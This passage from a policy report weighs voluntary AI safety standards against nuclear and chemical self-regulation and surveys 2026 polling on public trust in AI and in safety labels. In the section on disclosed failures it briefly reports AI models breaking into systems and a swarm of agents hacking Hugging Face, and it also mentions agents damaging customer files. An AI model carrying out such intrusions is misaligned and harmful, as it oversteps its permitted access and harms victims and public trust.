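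Outside audits alone are not enough, as the chemical industry found after 2005. They seem to help most when the auditor examines performance and someone can impose serious consequences for poor results. Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations watch people operate a reactor, and the company running it knows that its insurer, its peers and ultimately the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may act on what they find.

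In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly wrote that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, have impartial checks, and give members a forum for updating the rules. This is a reasonable reading of the record, but the evidence for it is thin because the programmes differ in many ways, and INPO, which has the strongest penalties, is the one that researchers can't compare with non-members.

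### How closely these industries resemble AI

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent for AI. Only a few companies build frontier models and, as in nuclear power, a disaster at one could bring strict regulation on all of them. But when INPO began, American electricity companies mostly served separate areas at prices set by regulators, so they lost little by helping each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers. Nuclear inspectors also have decades of experience of what a well-run reactor looks like, while AI evaluators are still working out how to test a frontier model.

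No American agency licenses AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors. The export controls the government used against Anthropic in June 2026 weren't tied to a published standard. The threat of such controls may make companies anxious to please officials without giving them a clear reason to test more carefully.

Responsible Care is closer to the AI industry's present arrangements. After a series of alarming incidents, competing companies made broad promises with few numerical limits and kept control over how to carry them out. The White House accord adds outside auditors, as the chemical industry did in 2005, but it still lets companies decide what counts as good enough. The accident results suggest that even a programme like this could reduce failures that hurt the developers themselves, such as agents that damage a customer's files. The pollution results raise doubts about whether it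 would reduce harms to everyone else.

Ford required its suppliers to get ISO 14001 certification, which gives some support to the idea that large customers could enforce an AI standard the same way. They would have less reason to require a certificate covering dangers such as biological weapons.

DNA synthesis poses the type of danger most similar to AI's. A supplier that screens orders and an AI developer that filters questions about pathogens are both trying to stop a few malicious users without obstructing many legitimate ones. Both lose business if they screen more strictly than their competitors. But a DNA supplier can examine every order before it ships anything, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights can't see what people later ask the model.

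AI also lacks the kind of data that exposed the weakness of Responsible Care. King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required chemical plants to report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme, and they warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries. A similar study of AI would need comparable reports of incidents and test results from every frontier developer, including those that refuse to adopt the standard.

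## Do voluntary standards make the public trust AI more?

Chemical companies started Responsible Care partly to repair their industry's reputation after Bhopal, and AI companies have a similar problem. In late September 2026, 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most Americans want outsiders to test AI models, and they prefer compulsory rules to voluntary ones. It is much less clear whether adopting a voluntary standard would make them trust a company more. The few experiments on AI safety labels give mixed results, and one suggests that a label helps only if people already trust whoever issued it.

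### Trust in products, companies and overseers

Someone can trust a chatbot to summarise a letter but distrust the company that made it and the government that is supposed to supervise that company. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and found that 49% used AI chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. Yet 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none that the government could regulate it effectively (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026).

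Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,152 adults, found that people were using AI much more than a year earlier but trusted it about as little as before. A company therefore can't treat rising sales as evidence that the public trusts it.

A standard can make people trust a product or company more without making it more trustworthy, and vice versa. *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little to verify the sites it certified, so a dubious site could cheaply get a seal that made it look more trustworthy. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised.

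A standard could also make AI safer without making the public trust it more. Most ChatGPT users probably never heard about the flaws that government testers found and OpenAI fixed in 2025. If a standard required developers to publish such findings, people might worry more about a product even though fixing the flaws had made it safer.

### Whom people want to test AI

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 37% wanted each company to do it. People could choose more than one answer. The survey also found some support for industry standards. Only 16% thought each company should write its own rules, but 53% thought companies should work together on a shared set, almost as many as the 54% who wanted the government to write them.

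Support for the industry is lower when people have to choose between it and the government. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 62% of likely voters preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. Voters also preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%. Among those aged 18 to 34, 50% preferred required review.

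The institute recruited its sample from opt-in online panels, which anyone can join. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) leaves such polls out of a comparison of AI surveys because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% agreed when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question.

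Better samples also show strong support for outside standards. Quinnipiac telephoned 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The question didn't offer a voluntary standard as an alternative, so the poll doesn't show how many people would be dissatisfied with one.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Three times as many people chose the government as chose the companies, but 35% weren't sure. After the White House accord, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI, and independent experts again came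 first.

| Poll | When and whom | Question | Independent experts | Government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 2025, US adults | Who should test AI systems before release? | 72% | 48% | 37% (each company) |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Who should lead on safety standards? | Not offered | 62% | 24% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 adults | Who should have the final say in safety disputes? | Not offered | 49% | 16% |
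| Navigator Research | 1–5 October 2026, Americans nationwide | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | 48% | 33% (a new federal agency) | 21% |

People want the government in charge even though two-thirds of them doubt that it can regulate AI. These views are compatible, because someone can think that setting the rules is the government's job and still expect it to do the job badly. Party politics adds to the doubt. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 39% of 2,140 adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

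Independent experts may do well in polls partly because they belong to neither the government nor the industry. The term "independent experts" is also flattering, and it doesn't specify who chooses or pays them. Under the accord, each company can hire its own auditor. Some of the people who told Gallup they wanted independent experts might not count an auditor paid by the developer as one.

Attitudes outside the United States are similar. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie and colleagues, 2025), the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. Of those surveyed, 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% thought regulation was necessary. In the 2023 edition, which covered 17 countries, three-quarters of people said they would be more willing to trust AI if assurance mechanisms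 were in place, such as monitoring, independent ethical review or certification.

That last figure measures only how people expect they would react, so it isn't direct evidence that standards increase trust. People can easily agree that they would trust a product more if somebody checked it. KPMG also sells AI assurance, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

### The trend since the 2023 commitments

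In August 2023, weeks after seven companies made the first White House commitments, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Quinnipiac's 74% in September 2026 is lower, but the two figures are not comparable because Quinnipiac asked a different question, about the leaders of AI companies in general, and wording has a large effect on answers about AI. For example, 9% of people told Gallup in 2026 that AI does more good than harm when they could also answer that the two were equal. Quinnipiac did not offer that choice, and 34% expected more good than harm.

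Gallup has asked since 2023 whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share who trusted them "a lot" or "some" rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 (Gallup, *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*), then fell to 27% in May 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20% in the last year.

Answers to Pew's question about general attitudes to AI have barely changed over the same period. In the summer of 2023, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned. In June 2026 the figures were 52% and 9%. Pew's newest survey, of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, used a wider set of questions and found that views had become more negative. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people thought AI was moving too fast,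 and that young adults accounted for much of the growing worry about its effects on education and the environment.

Trust in businesses is therefore slightly higher than in 2023, while concern about AI is as widespread as it was. Neither result measures the effect of the commitments and safety frameworks, without which trust might have been lower or the same. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and shops that have never made a safety commitment. Over the same three years, companies also released far more capable models, workers worried about their jobs, and towns objected to data centres. Opposition to a new data centre nearby rose from 65% to 72% between March and September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

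A standard's effect would also be hard to detect because few people follow the subject. In Verasight's June poll, which asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. If one adult in ten heard about a new standard and it raised their trust by ten percentage points, a large effect, trust in the whole population would rise by one point, for example from 24% to 25%. A pollster would have to interview about 29,000 people before the standard and another 29,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

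Before-and-after comparisons can easily mislead, as polling around the accord shows. In early September, 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably. By 1–5 October, just after the signing, 46% viewed it favourably and 45% unfavourably, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). A supporter of the accord could present this change as an immediate success.

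But if each sample had about 1,000 people, which is typical for such polls, chance alone could explain the four-point rise, though the six-point fall in unfavourable views is harder to attribute to chance. People had also heard plenty of other AI news that month. In a poll of 2,545 adults by Ipsos (2026) between 9 and 13 October, 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). That poll asked a different question, so it doesn't show that the improvement had disappeared, but it gives little sign that the accord had reassured the country.

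The accord did not satisfy the demand for regulation either. Navigator found that 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60% in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 7 October also found that most voters wanted the government to write new rules (quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

### Experiments with labels and seals

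In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues described low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI to 302 people whose backgrounds matched census data. They asked how much people trusted each system and whether they would use it, with and without a certification label. The label produced a statistically significant increase in both trust and willingness to use the systems, and the increase was larger for high-stakes uses.

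The researchers also interviewed 12 people about what a label could tell them. Labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more easily than doubts about how well a model performed. This could limit the effect of safety evaluation labels, since those evaluations concern what a model can do.

*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result. In a preregistered online experiment, trust seals generally had no effect on people's trust in an AI system, but people who trusted the institution that issued the seal did trust the system more. This doesn't prove that a developer could raise trust by switching to a better-regarded certifier, because people who trust institutions may differ from others in many ways. But it is a bad sign for a seal from an industry body, since three-quarters of Americans distrust the industry's leaders.

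In both experiments, people judged AI systems in a survey and had little to lose if they were wrong. Someone who gives a certified system a higher score may still choose the free chatbot that a friend recommends. People also commonly use chatbots they don't trust, as Pew's figures on chatbot use show. Outside an experiment, no researcher makes sure that users notice a label. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, especially for a standard about biological weapons, which few people think about when they use a chatbot for everyday tasks.

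The experiments also show that trust in a system can rise without the system becoming more trustworthy. The label raised trust in the systems that Scharowski and colleagues described, even though the researchers changed nothing else about those systems. A company with a weak standard could hope for the same increase in trust.

A voluntary AI standard might weaken support for a binding law even if it did little for trust in the companies. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on environmental policy with voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less inclined to seek strict government rules when they learned that companies had adopted even a modest voluntary programme, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. Support for regulation grew in 2026 despite the accord,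 but there is no comparison group to show whether it would have grown faster without the accord.

Researchers could settle much of this with a cheap survey experiment. They could describe the same AI model to everyone, but randomly vary whether the developer, an industry body, a government agency or an independent group tested it, and whether the law required the test, making eight versions. If 25% of people trusted the model in one version and 35% in another, about 325 people per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. That is 2,600 people in all, roughly the size of the Ipsos poll. Participants could then choose a model for a real task, so that the researchers measured use as well as stated trust.

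### Reassurance or suspicion

AI companies expect outside checks to win people over, as Mark Zuckerberg implied at the signing of the accord. Polls offer some support for this. In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them, and the accord promises an outside auditor or evaluator. Many people also accept that companies should help write the rules, provided the companies work together. A company could reasonably argue that the public wants an independent audit more than any other part of a standard, whatever people think of the company's motives.

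But many people do suspect those motives. When Verasight asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry, only 9% of respondents thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Another 15% saw an even mix, and 33% weren't sure. Companies have some room to persuade the large undecided group, but they start at a disadvantage.

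*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry-led standards lack credibility and can undermine better efforts, and that internal audits easily become "safety-washing". It cites FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI turned out to have had access to the questions and many of the answers. Even if a developer never trains on such material, outsiders have less reason to believe its scores.

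Their alternative is a standing board that would keep audit standards up to date and give the public and other affected groups a continuing say. They expect this to help maintain public trust, and point to aviation, nuclear energy, accounting and medicines, where independent bodies keep standards from merely reflecting industry practice. The argument is sensible, but it rests on comparisons with other industries, not on measurements of whether people trust AI more under one arrangement than another.

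There is also little evidence that self-set tests increase suspicion. Verasight's poll shows that people are suspicious, but it doesn't show that the companies' proposals made them so. Someone who already distrusted OpenAI would probably distrust its proposals too. For now it is safer to conclude that a standard written by the companies would reassure fewer people than one from a body the public already respects. Independence alone might not be enough, because most people have never heard of METR or SecureBio and would have to learn why these groups deserve their trust.

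### What disclosed failures do to confidence

The incidents of 2026 gave the public many reasons to trust AI less. Besides the break-ins by Anthropic's models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face in July. Bloomberg's report on the Quinnipiac poll, carried by Claims Journal, links such breaches to growing fears of a catastrophe.

Quinnipiac's polls don't show a general loss of confidence in AI. In March, before these incidents, 55% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53% in late September. The samples were small enough to miss a change of up to about five points, so the incidents may have had a modest effect, but the polls would have detected a collapse in confidence. People may also have separated their own experience from the wider danger, since someone who has just read about the Hugging Face attack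 can still find a chatbot useful for recipes.

The incidents may have done more to change what people worry about and how urgently they want politicians to act. In Ipsos's October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for widespread job losses and 33% for human extinction. Navigator found that the share of Americans who ranked AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 11% in August to 16% in September and 21% in early October. Many election candidates were also campaigning against AI expansion at the time, so the incidents can't be the only cause of the rise.

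Experiments on vaccines suggest that whether revealing a failure hurts a developer depends on the kind of trust involved. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested different messages on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. People who read openly about a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust in the authorities.

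An AI company might see the same pattern, with fewer people willing to use a model after reading about its failures but more willing to believe the company's next report. The comparison is limited because an AI company profits from its models, while a health authority doesn't profit from each dose. Cynical readers might assume a company had admitted a small problem to hide a larger one.

Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), in *Stealing thunder*, found that people rated an organisation as more credible when it revealed its own crisis than when someone else revealed it first. A company that expects a failure to become public therefore seems to have good reason to disclose it first. It has much less reason to do so if it thinks the failure will stay secret, as a failed test inside a laboratory may.

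Reporting failures puts an honest developer at a disadvantage. If one company reports five failures and its rival reports none, many readers will conclude that the first company's models are more dangerous, although that company may have tested more thoroughly. Readers of the fictional Heron model's test results might admire the company for delaying the release, or they might remember only that a red team broke through the safeguards.

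A standard could reduce this disadvantage by making every company that adopts it report the same kinds of failure, within the same time and with the same detail about how hard the testers tried. Companies that didn't adopt it could still leave their failures unreported, which is a good argument for making at least the reporting rules mandatory. The public would support that, since 89% of people in Verasight's poll wanted the law to require AI companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems.
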